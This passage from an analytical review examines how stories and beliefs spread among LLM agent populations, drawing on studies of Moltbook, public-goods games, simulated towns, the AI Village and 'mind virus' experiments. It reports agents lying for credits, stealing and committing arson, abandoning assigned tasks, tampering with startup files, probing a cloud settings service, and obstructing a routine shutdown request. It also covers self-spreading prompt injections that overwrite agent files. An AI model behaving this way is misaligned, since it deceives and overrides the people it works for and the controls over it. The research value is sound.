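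Shared files can also give agents a common theme from the start. The default SOUL.md, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also describes the agent as waking up fresh each session, with its files as its memory. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) attributes much of the site's existential talk to such statements about impermanence in the agents' contexts. This fits *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which describes much of the apparent culture as isolated or weakly connected posts in a common style.

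### Influence that lasts as long as the context

Researchers disagree about how much these agents remember. Li, Li and Zhou list them as having memory, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues write that they have none that persists between sessions. Both descriptions can be partly right, as in the setup used by Wilson and colleagues. Each agent had a memory file, but its Moltbook routine only required it to save the time of its last visit. The harness also kept one long session running and replaced older material with a summary when the context was full. An agent could therefore remember a post from an earlier visit, but probably not in detail.

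Agents with so little memory should respond to the thread in front of them but be little affected by it days later. The evidence on hostility is consistent with this. Feng and colleagues found that 13.7 per cent of comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6 per cent of comments on other posts. A provocative topic might produce both the hostile post and the hostile comments, so influence may not explain all of the difference. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) found little evidence that negative sentiment spread from one day to the next. Most replies to negative posts were neutral.

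A case outside Moltbook comes closer to showing what agents do with text they have just read. In June 2026, thousands of agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments they ran in, and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses a record of what each agent could see before it wrote, which the Moltbook studies lack.

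They modelled three of the agents' decisions with simple rules for copying whatever was visible, each with one adjustable number. The rules reproduced how many agents gathered on each page, how often certain parts appeared in the names agents gave themselves, and how each page became consistent within itself but different from the others. The good fit shows that a population can develop local customs even if no member remembers them, as long as the pages remain for the next agent to read. It does not prove that every agent copied, since other rules might produce the same patterns.

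## Whether shared stories and surroundings change what agents do

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Sapiens* (2014) that people can cooperate in very large groups because they believe the same stories. If this also holds for AI agents, a shared narrative should affect what they give, take and destroy as well as what they write. The agents that copied one another's customs on the public wiki lost nothing by it, so a better test is a choice in which an agent must give something up to follow the story.

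Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, studied the Agta, a hunter-gatherer people in the Philippines. They asked people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers, and had 290 adults decide how much of a resource to keep and how much to give to others. People in camps with more skilled storytellers gave more. Each extra percentage point of nominations went with about 2.2 percentage points more giving, after the researchers allowed for camp size and how closely members were related.

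The stories often promote cooperation. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, turn out to be equally strong, and agree that the sun will light the day and the moon the night. Smith and colleagues propose that such stories work partly because they are public. Each person needs to know the rule and also to know that the others know it.

But a camp whose members already get on well may tell more stories. Smith and colleagues therefore suggested an experiment in which some people hear a cooperative story before a task and others do not. This experiment is easy to run with language models, which can play the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier games.

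### A game of giving

Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Stories*, ran such an experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. Their agents played a public goods game, a standard way of setting a group's interest against that of its members. In each of five rounds, every agent gets ten tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all the agents, including any that gave nothing. In a group of N agents, one that gives t tokens ends the round with

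payoff = 10 − t + 1.5 × (tokens given by all agents) / N

Suppose four agents have ten tokens each. If all of them give everything, the pool grows from 40 to 60 tokens and each agent ends with 15. If one gives nothing, the pool grows from 30 to 45 and each agent's share is 11.25. The three that gave end with that amount, while the fourth ends with 21.25 because it kept its own ten tokens. If nobody gives, each agent ends with 10. The group therefore does best when everyone gives, but each token returns only 0.375 to the agent that gave it.

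Before the game, the researchers gave each agent one of twelve prompts. Eight contained stories about cooperation, including a folktale about a turnip, an Iroquois legend about a peacemaker and a summary of the *Odyssey*. For comparison, two contained nonsensical stories, one told the agent to maximise its own reward, and one had no story. All four agents in a group had the same prompt, and the researchers ran 100 games with each prompt. They then repeated the games with one of the four agents never giving anything.

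| Prompt | Share of tokens given when all four agents have it | Share given by three such agents when the fourth never gives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own reward | 48% | 50% |
| No story | 55% | 49% |
| Nonsensical stories (average of two) | 69% | 60% |
| Cooperative stories (average of eight) | 86% | 61% |

Agents with a cooperative story gave 31 percentage points more than agents with no story. But nonsensical stories of about the same length also raised giving, by 14 points, and one of them did slightly better than the *Odyssey*. Comparing cooperative stories with nonsensical ones is a fairer way to judge what a story's message adds, and that difference is 17 points. This figure is approximate because the nonsensical stories had themes of their own, such as creative problem solving.

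The effect changed little with group size. Agents without a story gave 55 per cent in groups of four and 54 per cent in groups of 32, while agents with the turnip story gave 95 and 98 per cent. An agent that weighed its own gain should give less in the larger group, where a token returns less than 0.05 to its giver, so the agents apparently took little account of how much they would get back.

### What the prompt told the agents to do

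The researchers introduced each story with a sentence that began "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", and added that the agent's mother had read it every night. This is close to an instruction, so a model that gives generously after reading it may be following the prompt, which is different from being affected by a story it came across on a message board. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing agents the same story as an ordinary post, with no comment on how it influences them.

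It is also unclear whether the agents needed a story. The cooperative texts are full of words about teamwork. Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues report in a follow-up, also titled *The Power of Stories*, that such words still seemed to increase cooperation without the narrative, though less than the full story did. They call this result preliminary and give no figures for it. A plain request to be generous would have been another useful comparison, and they acknowledge that anyone who wants a particular strategy could ask for it directly.

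The experimenters also chose the stories, so the games cannot show that agents would invent a story with this effect. This matters less for whether stories change what agents do. When a group writes its own story, the events that inspired it may also change the group's behaviour, and supplying the text avoids that problem. The experiment shows that some texts can change a costly choice, at least when the prompt presents them as an influence.

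The procedure that Großmann and colleagues describe provides much less evidence about the effect of sharing a story. Each agent receives its own story and is not told what the others have read, so the mechanism that Smith and colleagues propose, in which people know that everyone else knows the story, had no obvious way to operate. Four agents that each became more generous on their own would produce the same result. A direct test would give all the agents the same story but tell only half of the groups that everyone had read it.

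The agents could see how much the group gave, and this made a large difference. When one agent never gave, the average for the cooperative stories fell from 86 to 61 per cent, almost the same as for the nonsensical stories. Four of the eight cooperative stories did worse than both nonsensical ones. Großmann and colleagues write that the ranking of the stories stayed broadly the same, but these figures suggest that most of the benefit of the cooperative message was gone. The stories may have helped mainly by getting agents to give generously at the start, which they then continued to do as long as they saw others doing the same.

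### When the stories differ

In another 400 games, the researchers gave each of the four agents a story picked at random from all twelve prompts. Agents told to maximise their own reward now did best, with 90.9 tokens over the five rounds. Agents given a folktale about an old man and his sons did worst, with 63.6, although that story had led agents to give the most when all four shared it. Großmann and colleagues conclude that giving agents different stories reverses the effect of a shared one and that collaboration declines.

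However, a payoff is not a measure of giving. Each agent receives 50 tokens over the five rounds, and every token in the pool adds half a token to the group's total. The average payoff in any group is therefore

average payoff = 50 + 25 × (share of tokens given)

Across the twelve prompts, the average payoff in the mixed groups was about 69.4 tokens, which means the agents gave about 77 per cent of their tokens. In the twelve kinds of uniform group, agents gave 78 per cent on average. So mixing the stories hardly changed how much the agents gave overall, though it did change who profited.

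The same arithmetic accounts for the poor result of the agents with the old man's story. In uniform groups they gave 96 per cent of their tokens, or 48 out of 50. Suppose that such an agent gives just as much in a mixed group, where the other three give an average of 38.8 tokens each. It should end with

50 − 48 + 0.375 × (48 + 3 × 38.8) ≈ 63.7

which is almost exactly what these agents earned. The story seems to have affected their giving as much as before, but they now shared the proceeds with agents that gave less.

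The selfish agents appear to have changed more. Their payoff implies that they gave about 4 of their 50 tokens in mixed groups, compared with 24 in groups of only selfish agents. They may have learned that the others would give anyway.

Some agents in the mixed groups had selfish or nonsensical prompts, so the games do not show what happens when agents believe different but equally cooperative stories. Four agents with different cooperative stories might do as well as four that all read about the turnip. In that case, the benefit would come from the stories' cooperative message rather than from agents sharing the same story. Großmann and colleagues leave this comparison to future work.

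Their follow-up added a choice between two kinds of generosity. Four agents played ten rounds, and each could give to a pool for the whole group or to a smaller pool shared with one other agent. A token in either pool becomes 1.5 tokens in total, but the giver gets back 0.75 from the small pool and half that from the large one. Agents with cooperative stories put most of their tokens into the large pool, giving up some of their own return to spread the benefit more widely. The researchers ran only ten games per story in this condition. In mixed groups, the selfish agents again earned the most.

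### Whether the effect lasts

An agent reads a story once but sees new results after every round, so the story might matter less as the game goes on. Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, found a similar decline with a much smaller cue than a story, the name of the game. In ten games with four agents running on GPT-4o mini, they told two agents that the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and the other two that it was called the "Taxation Game". In the first round, the teamwork agents gave 75 per cent of their money and the taxation agents 30 per cent. By the fifth round, the figures were 55 and 45 per cent, so the gap had shrunk from 45 points to 10.

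The names may have lost their influence with time, but both kinds of agent were playing in the same games. A generous agent that keeps getting back less than it hoped may cut its gifts, and a stingy one may become more generous when it sees others giving. Großmann and colleagues' uniform groups are evidence for this explanation. Agents with the old man's story gave an average of 96 per cent over five rounds. Even if they had given everything in the first four rounds, they must have given 80 per cent in the last. The effect of that story therefore faded little, if at all, as long as every agent had it. (The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

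The number of past rounds in an agent's context can also change its choices, even without a story. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always cooperated in one social dilemma when its context included no earlier rounds, but only about 70 per cent of the time when it included the last 80. In another dilemma, it always cooperated when its context included no earlier rounds, almost never when it included one, and 99 per cent of the time when it included three. To test whether a narrative's effect fades, researchers would therefore need a control group that plays the same number of rounds without the narrative.

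*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently refuse to cooperate in social dilemmas that last only one round, whether or not they reason before answering. The older Llama 3.1 gave away more than half of its tokens with no story at all, so a cooperative story only had to strengthen an existing tendency. A story might have less effect on a model that gives nothing by default, or it might have more effect because the model's giving has more room to increase.

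### Five towns, four models

The free-riding experiment suggests that an agent's neighbours can affect its behaviour more than the story it was given. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed agents among different neighbours for much longer, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. An agent can walk around the town, vote, write blog posts and pay others, and it dies if its energy runs out. It can also punch another agent, steal its credits or set fire to a building, although the prompts describe all of these as crimes.

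All the agents in a town ran on one model, except in the fifth town, which had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT agents. The ten roles and starting conditions were the same in every town. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models, so the results do not show how each company's best model would behave.

| Model | Alive after 15 days in a town of its own | Violations per 100 actions there | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
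|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The Grok town died out within four days, and three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived to the end. The model made a large difference. Two of the Gemini agents in the mixed town, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of that town's 237 violations.

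Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour also shifts towards the norms of the agents around it, an effect they call "normative drift". Their evidence is a large fall in violations by Grok agents and a very small rise in violations by Claude agents. These two changes need separate explanations.

### Why the Grok agents calmed down

The three Grok agents in the mixed town took 2,277 actions. At the Grok town's violation rate, about 105 of these would have been violations, but only 10 were. Chance within a single run is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

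The agents may have picked up a more peaceful norm, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, but they may also have had fewer fights to respond to. In the Grok town, an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor hit back within the same minute. Thefts and threats followed in the next hour and a half. If agents commit most violations in response to earlier ones, a few calmer neighbours can reduce the number of violations without the other agents learning a new norm.

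The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the role. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", and its description lists physical confrontation as one way to do so. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role, and the three Grok agents were a scientist, a designer of new capabilities and an intelligence specialist. The rate for the Grok town is an average over all ten roles, including the more combative ones. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer, but Akkil and colleagues do not report those figures.

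They attribute the fall to a "low-violation majority" in the mixed town, but elsewhere in the paper they say the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". Most of the agents broke few rules, while two broke a great many, so it is hard to say which behaviour a newcomer would take to be the local norm.

Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of restraint within the group. But according to *Emergence World*, an earlier web page by Emergence AI, the company behind the project, violations levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, and those deaths are probably the simpler explanation.

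### Why one Claude agent stole

One agent, Kade, accounts for the rise in Claude's violations. Kade, whose role was to take risks that others avoid, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. By the time of these violations, Flora had been setting fire to buildings for days and had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade sent Flora a threatening message that listed the fires, then stole credits from Flora twice.

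Emergence AI describes this on its web page as Claude agents that "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft". But Kade targeted only the agent that had burned its home, and its message objected to arson. An agent that had adopted a norm of theft should also steal from agents that have done it no harm, and should stop objecting when others steal or burn. Anagnou and Salge define norms by behaviour, as something members keep going through their reactions. By that definition, Kade may even have been enforcing the rule against fires, though it broke another rule to do so.

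The thefts look more like retaliation than normative drift. Akkil and colleagues also call them retaliatory, but still count them as an example of drift. The difference matters for predicting the agent's next actions, because a retaliating agent should stop stealing once the fires stop, whereas one that has adopted a new norm should continue.

The Claude town cannot settle the matter because nobody there burned anything down. The software can stage a shock or add a single hostile agent to a town, so researchers could burn Kade's home in a town of otherwise peaceful Claude agents. If Kade steals there too, the provocation is enough to make it steal. Placing Kade among thieves and arsonists that always leave it alone would test whether it picks up their habits just by seeing them.

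Three violations are also very few. Suppose that Kade had the same tendency to break rules in both towns, at the rate of three in 4,122 actions. In 1,826 actions one would expect about 1.3 violations, and the chance of seeing none is

e^(−1.3) ≈ 0.27

so Kade's clean record in the Claude town could easily be luck. The three acts also belong to a single quarrel, which makes them closer to one event than to three. One of them, the threat, is not even among the punches, thefts and fires that the paper says it counts.

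Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report figures for only one run per town. They say the general outcome was the same each time, though the numbers varied. Ten agents that share a town influence one another, so a single run is closer to one observation than to ten. Estimating how often a Claude agent steals in a mixed population would require counting the agents that stole in each of many runs.

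### What agents announced and what they did

The Claude town, however, had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues used a model to flag possible lies in the agents' records, checked the flags against each agent's account balance, and confirmed 18 cases there. Typically, an agent with credits left told several others that it had none and would soon shut down.

The mixed town had 12 confirmed deceptions, none of them by Claude agents. At the Claude town's rate, two Claude agents would have produced about four. The difference may not mean much, because deceptions tend to come in clusters, as when one agent sends the same false plea to five others. But if living among agents that deceived had generally lowered the Claude agents' standards, one would expect them to have lied more in the mixed town than in the Claude town.

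Agents' messages can also differ greatly from their actions. Someone who read only the messages would have thought the Grok town very corrupt, because its agents made about 25 explicit offers to trade something for a vote and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, however, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes.

In one case a shared account did lead to a series of recorded actions. Agents in the mixed town proposed creating a new member called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for Lux. The town hall passed their welcome protocol and an act to restore the town's chronicles. Two of them, Kade and the other Claude agent, published a letter telling Lux that its arrival would change everything.

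This is closer to a group's own narrative than anything in the public goods games, because the agents invented Lux themselves and built on one another's plans. But an agent that had read only the town hall's record would also have had reason to expect a newcomer, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour was due to the story and how much to the false entry in that record.

The Gemini town had the highest rate of violations, and Akkil and colleagues also describe it as having elaborate shared narratives with no basis in the recorded facts. The stories may have contributed to the violations, but the same model produced both. The researchers varied only the models and did not run any town with its stories removed, so the study can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of the model.

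### Histories that no one reads

A story cannot change what an agent does if it never reaches that agent. Many stories in the AI Village, a long-running project of the research initiative AI Digest, never reach the agents that act. The project began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. The agents run on different companies' models and share a group chat while they pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

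Kozobarich found that the agents keep exhaustive records but rarely return to them. They write histories of the Village that no one reads and guides for newcomers that they never show to newcomers. They also write down lessons and later relearn them. The agents can now search the Village's history, but using it has not become part of how they work.

The texts in *TerraLingua* outlast the agents that wrote them and influence what later agents do. But Kozobarich points out that they helped form a collective memory only when later agents read and reused them. A large archive is therefore poor evidence that a population's past influences its present. Researchers would learn more by counting how often an agent opens a file before it acts.

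Some accounts in the Village did influence the agents. For an anti-poverty project, they built a web page that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents took the reply as evidence that their tool was useful and saved this in memory as something to mention in all further messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

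On another occasion, agents spent a day looking for a document that one or more of them had made up. When people told them it did not exist, they treated the correction as an attempt to deceive them. An agent who later wrote a history of the Village called this a "formative moment". In a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs, DeepSeek claimed to find a coded reference to eggs in the irregular spacing of GPT-5's program. There was no hidden message, but the group voted GPT-5 out.

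In these cases a false account led agents to send emails, spend a day searching and expel a member. The false accounts probably had this effect because they were in the memory file or recent chat, which the harness gives an agent at the start of every session, whereas an agent has to decide to look up an old history. They were also directly relevant to what the agents were doing at the time, unlike most of the histories.

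OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that messages between the company's agents influenced how they behaved and reasoned, and that agents adopted goals from one another.

Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site and does not present it as a controlled experiment. There was no second Village in which the agents never saved the claim about Heifer, so it is unknown how many of the exaggerated emails they would have sent anyway. A model writing to persuade a charity might invent a satisfied customer even without the saved claim. Deleting that line from half of the agents' memory files and comparing the two groups' later emails would test this.

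## Beliefs that tell their holders to spread them

The AI Village agents saved their claim about Heifer together with an instruction to repeat it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies beliefs that come with such an instruction. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that, once an agent adopts it, changes the agent's behaviour in ways that lead other agents to adopt it. Chain letters spread among people in a similar way.

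The museum agents' flood legend would become a mind virus if it came to include a duty to tell every newcomer, and if agents that adopted the legend acted on that duty. Popularity alone doesn't make a story a mind virus. The agents may retell the flood because it is dramatic, or because a newcomer asks why deletions need approval.

Text can also spread because software copies it. Some harnesses store every incoming message and later paste it into other agents' contexts, so a malicious instruction can spread without persuading any agent. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described an early attack in which prompts replicate from one agent to the next. In *AgentWorm* (2026), text that travelled in files stayed nearly exact however many agents it passed through, but text that agents had to write out degraded, which limited its spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that planted text can pass between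 separate assistants through documents their users share, though in that study an outside service kept restoring the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a belief spreads only if one agent's ordinary messages get another agent to adopt it and pass it on.

### A coding team with one believer

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. Each had its own memory file and could message the others. Five had ordinary instructions, took subtasks from a queue and edited the same files. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt contained a belief and a drive to spread it.

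The harmless beliefs were that people should protect whales and that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. The harmful ones were that one country should dominate the world (in versions for China, the United States and Germany) and that AI should dominate humans. At the end, the agents received a warning that their context was about to be cleared and had one more turn to save what was important to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption.

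For the belief about whales, an agent scored 1 if it only repeated what it had heard, and 3 only if it added arguments or projects of its own. This is much stricter than the count in Project Sid, where one mention of spaghetti was enough. But the scoring standard differed between beliefs, so their adoption rates are not strictly comparable. The agents' ordinary instructions also told them to record ideas from teammates, so some of what they saved may reflect that instruction more than any change in their aims.

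Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B all proved susceptible to AI supremacy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. The belief in AI welfare spread in all of these models except DeepSeek, which failed to write it to memory, apparently for lack of skill. (None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026.)

Safety training probably explains much of the difference in how harmless and harmful beliefs spread, but the wording of the texts may also have contributed. The researchers tuned the harmful texts on Gemini alone, because every attempt with Haiku had failed, so GPT-5.4 and Sonnet were immune to text written for another company's model. The tuning can't be the whole explanation, since the text on AI welfare also spread in models it was not tuned for.

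In another version, the planted agent could reach only one teammate, which could then reach the rest. Adoption was low because the belief seldom spread past that teammate. So in the main version, one agent was mostly persuading five others directly, which is a weaker result than showing that agents who adopt the belief pass it on.

### What the team did

Haiku agents that took up the cause of whales wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, although they had no email. A team of Gemini agents exposed to the idea of AI supremacy stopped their assigned work, wrote manifestos and changed a startup file so that a slogan would keep reappearing. One of them also sent a request to an internal settings service of the cloud machine it ran on.

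Papadopoulos and colleagues saw that last kind of escalation in 1 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. Tampering with startup files and writing programs to spread the text were much more common. The evidence that teams abandoned their tasks comes from a case study, which gives no count of how often this happened.

It is hard to tell how much of this behaviour came from the belief. The planted agent told its teammates to put their assignments aside, and in the whale team it gave them a whale project. A model trained to be helpful might accept a new task from a colleague whatever its purpose. One could test this by having the planted agent assign the same project without the appeal on behalf of whales, and comparing how many agents switch.

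Agents that had taken up a harmful belief also often discussed converting or "purging" those that had not, even in conversations without the planted agent. One agent urged another to cut off a teammate that had not replied. This resembles a norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense, because members reacted to others who failed to conform. But the planted prompts already called for pressure on agents that kept working, so the group may only have extended that instruction.

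### Ten hops with an empty context

To test whether a belief could spread without its first believer, the researchers built a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent had its own computer with an empty memory file and a SOUL.md file, which the harness placed in its system prompt. The first agent's SOUL.md contained the planted belief, and the newcomer it met had OpenClaw's default version. Each agent had up to ten turns to send messages. The harness then cleared the context, so the newcomer could carry the belief to its next meeting only in its files.

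Each such transfer from one agent to another is a hop. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop and divided them among the agents that had taken up the text at the previous one. With ten meetings per hop, for example, if five agents took up the text at one hop, each met two newcomers at the next. A newcomer counted as having taken up the text if its files contained something likely to make it pass the content on, even if the original belief was gone.

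Separate questions measured the belief without asking about it directly. In one, a user planned to shut down a fleet of outdated AI agents and wanted tips on doing it smoothly. The belief changed how an agent answered this otherwise routine request. The agent, which had adopted a belief in AI welfare, replied that it was not "the right mind" to give such advice because it had just read files about minds that treated one another as having worth.

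In some texts, the belief stayed mostly intact over ten hops. In others it faded, but newcomers took up the text about as often as before. One text began as a claim that agents depended on American civilisation and ended as a remark about the processor and operating system they ran on. In another, the position on AI rights disappeared, leaving only a custom in which each mind takes the next one seriously and asks it to do the same.

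Part of the change came from agents merging the planted text with the default SOUL.md. The rest resembles the retelling chains described earlier, since agents reworded the message into something they found more acceptable. Beliefs that lasted often did so because agents copied the text word for word.

The design partly favoured this outcome. Agents that would not pass anything on dropped out at each hop, so any message that reached the tenth hop had to include some push to spread it, but not necessarily the belief. However, nothing in the design guaranteed that agents would keep spreading messages at the same rate. A population may therefore keep passing on a message long after the belief that started it has been lost, and counting the agents that pass it on would not reveal the loss.

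### Harmful acts and an invented ancestry

Papadopoulos and colleagues also planted written requests for agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, tamper with a program that records changes to code, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an unknown installation script. All four requests spread among Haiku agents as well as Gemini agents, once the researchers found wording that made the act seem useful. Haiku's resistance to harmful ideologies therefore did not extend to every harmful request, though a request to send out secrets failed completely with Haiku.

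The story around an act may matter more to an agent than the act itself. One newcomer that agreed to copy the cryptocurrency text wrote that it did so "not because of the crypto angle" but because it liked the idea of agents building something like a culture that lasts after their contexts are cleared.

In longer runs of 20 hops, where only SOUL.md was kept between meetings, agents added new material to the texts. One version gained a growing list of the agents that had carried it. Such changes accumulated in two of the four texts and mostly died out in the other two. When the researchers tested the surviving versions in 50 new meetings each, some succeeded more often than the originals. But with 50 meetings, chance typically shifts a success rate near one half by about seven percentage points, and the best of several versions will tend to look better than it is.

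### Where an agent keeps the text

The researchers also recorded where each agent stored the texts that contained a request to act. About 88 per cent of the agents that took up such a text from another agent put it in SOUL.md, and the rest used other files.

| Where the agent kept the text | Passed it on | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
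| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap arises before the receiver has any say. Text in SOUL.md is always in the agent's context, whereas text in another file can go unread, like the histories in the AI Village. Agents that used other files often did not even mention the text to the newcomer. If one leaves out the failures on the sender's side, the success rates are

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.22) ≈ 71 per cent for SOUL.md

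0.17 / (0.17 + 0.14) ≈ 55 per cent for other files

which are much closer.

However, the agents chose where to put the text. An agent that chose a side file may have been warier of the content from the start, or may have saved only part of it. Moving the same text from one file to the other before the agent's next session would show how much the location itself matters.

### How many meetings a belief needs

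Suppose that an agent passes a text on with probability p at each meeting, and that it meets k agents that have not seen the text. On average it produces k × p new holders. The number of holders grows from one generation to the next if this product is above 1, which means that

k > 1/p

For p = 0.55, the threshold is 1/0.55, or about 1.8 meetings per agent, so two are enough. Each holder then produces 1.1 new holders on average, and one holder becomes about 2.6 after ten generations. For p = 0.17, the threshold is 5.9, so each agent would need six meetings. p averages about 0.50 across both ways of storing the text, and at that value two meetings are barely enough.

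Even above the threshold, a text can die out by bad luck while it has few holders. Let q be the chance that this happens to a text with one holder, and suppose every holder meets two newcomers. A meeting leads nowhere if the newcomer doesn't take up the text, or if it does but its own line of successors dies out later. With p = 0.55, both meetings lead nowhere with probability

q = (0.45 + 0.55q)²

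The smaller solution is about 0.67, so about two out of three such texts disappear even though the average number of holders grows. With four meetings per holder, only about 5 per cent disappear.

The value of p would be different in other settings. The agents in the chain had little to do except talk to each other. Agents with tasks passed the texts on less often, and a short warning in a newcomer's instructions stopped the spread almost completely. The value also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, whereas Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass the text on even when it was in its own SOUL.md, and warned the other agent instead. If half the agents in a population ran on a model that never took up the text, p would fall from 0.55 to about 0.28 and each holder would need four meetings. As a text spreads, its holders also meet fewer agents that have not seen it.

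### No second hop on Moltbook

The researchers planted all of these beliefs and requests and tuned their wording until they spread. The experiments therefore show that such texts can exist, but not that a group of agents would produce one without help.

The texts also spread poorly in a more realistic setting, a local copy of Moltbook that six agents had filled with posts and comments. Each newcomer found a planted post at the top of the site. If the agent saved the post's content to its files, the harness cleared its context and let it write a post, which became the planted post for the next newcomer. Some planted posts got a newcomer to save their content, but the post that newcomer wrote never got another agent to do the same.

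This was true even of a harmless text about a custom of welcoming new members. An agent that adopted it wrote a long reflection on being "the process of being-welcoming" and covered the actual steps in one sentence. The other posts on the site were full of similar philosophy and seem to have diluted the message. The only version that partly succeeded used an installation script to overwrite the agent's SOUL.md, so software did the copying instead of the agent.

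Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched the real Moltbook, using posts up to 18 March 2026. After they removed the token spam, about 700,000 posts remained. They used keywords and a model's judgement to narrow these to roughly 2,000 attempts to start something like a mind virus, by about 400 authors. They then looked for later posts with the same links, phrases or meaning.

In the most prominent attempt, agents were asked to post in a forum called "askmoltys" and to repeat the request in all their future posts. Seven accounts wrote most of the posts, at closely matched intervals. Some other agents did as asked, but activity ended soon after the seven accounts stopped posting. Apparently, the agents who complied did not persuade others to do the same.

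Crustafarianism came closer to spreading on its own. One agent wrote most of the posts promoting it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's SOUL.md and memory, but fewer than ten of the posts containing it came from agents other than the main promoter. People who had read about the religion may have prompted some of the other agents' posts.

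The search could find only posts that openly asked agents to spread something. It would miss a belief that agents passed on without being asked, or one that they saved and repeated elsewhere. Agents do influence one another outside experiments. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used a public wiki to coordinate. But they used it to help one another with a test rather than to spread a belief for its own sake.

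### A preference that no message mentions

A disposition can also spread through text that appears unrelated to it. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that a model told to favour a certain number may also become more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the number 613 is linked to lions. Nobody knows exactly why such links exist.

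The researchers told the first of six agents to love a number of this kind and to spread that love. The first agent talked to the second, the second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times, and repeated the procedure for 20 conversations. They discarded the runs, under 1 per cent, in which a message named the animal. For comparison, agents in other chains talked about numbers picked at random.

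The comparison with random-number chains was necessary because talking about any number could make "lion" more common. With the most effective number, the second agent answered "lion" about 25 times as often as in the random-number chains, and the sixth agent about 6 times as often. Averaged over all ten numbers chosen for lions, the increase was 6.3 times for the second agent and 2.1 times for the sixth. The effect was still statistically clear at the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested.

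These multiples sound more dramatic than they are because the original rate was so low. The first agent's rate for "lion" was 1,386 times the model's rate before any conversation. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the original rate was at most 0.07 per cent. The sixth agent's rate was 9.4 times the original, so it was at most 0.7 per cent, or about one answer in 150.

Weckbecker and colleagues also tried numbers that made the first agent answer factual questions more or less truthfully. In a chain of three Qwen agents, the average gap in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third, which is about three questions on the 684-question test. The conversations themselves lowered accuracy more. The third agent scored about 74 per cent whichever kind of number it had heard about, compared with 78.7 per cent for a model that had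 not taken part in a conversation.

The effect is small, but it means that contact between agents can change a disposition without their sharing any story about it. The agents only praise a number in their messages, so searching the messages for lions would not reveal the change. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so an agent running on another model could pick up the enthusiasm for 613 without the preference for lions.

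## How a shared story could change a model's persona

Like the talk about the number 613, a shared story may have effects beyond what it mentions. If the flood legend leads a museum agent to write as a solemn keeper of salvaged things, the agent may become reluctant to delete any file, including those no accident ever affected. The story would then have changed the agent's actions by changing its persona.

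### One model, many characters

To predict text well, a language model must continue a president's speech in a different style from an argument on a forum. *Role play with large language models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) argues that role play is a useful way to think about what these models do. On this view, a chatbot that writes that it is afraid is producing a line that suits a character, and researchers can study the character without deciding whether the program feels anything.

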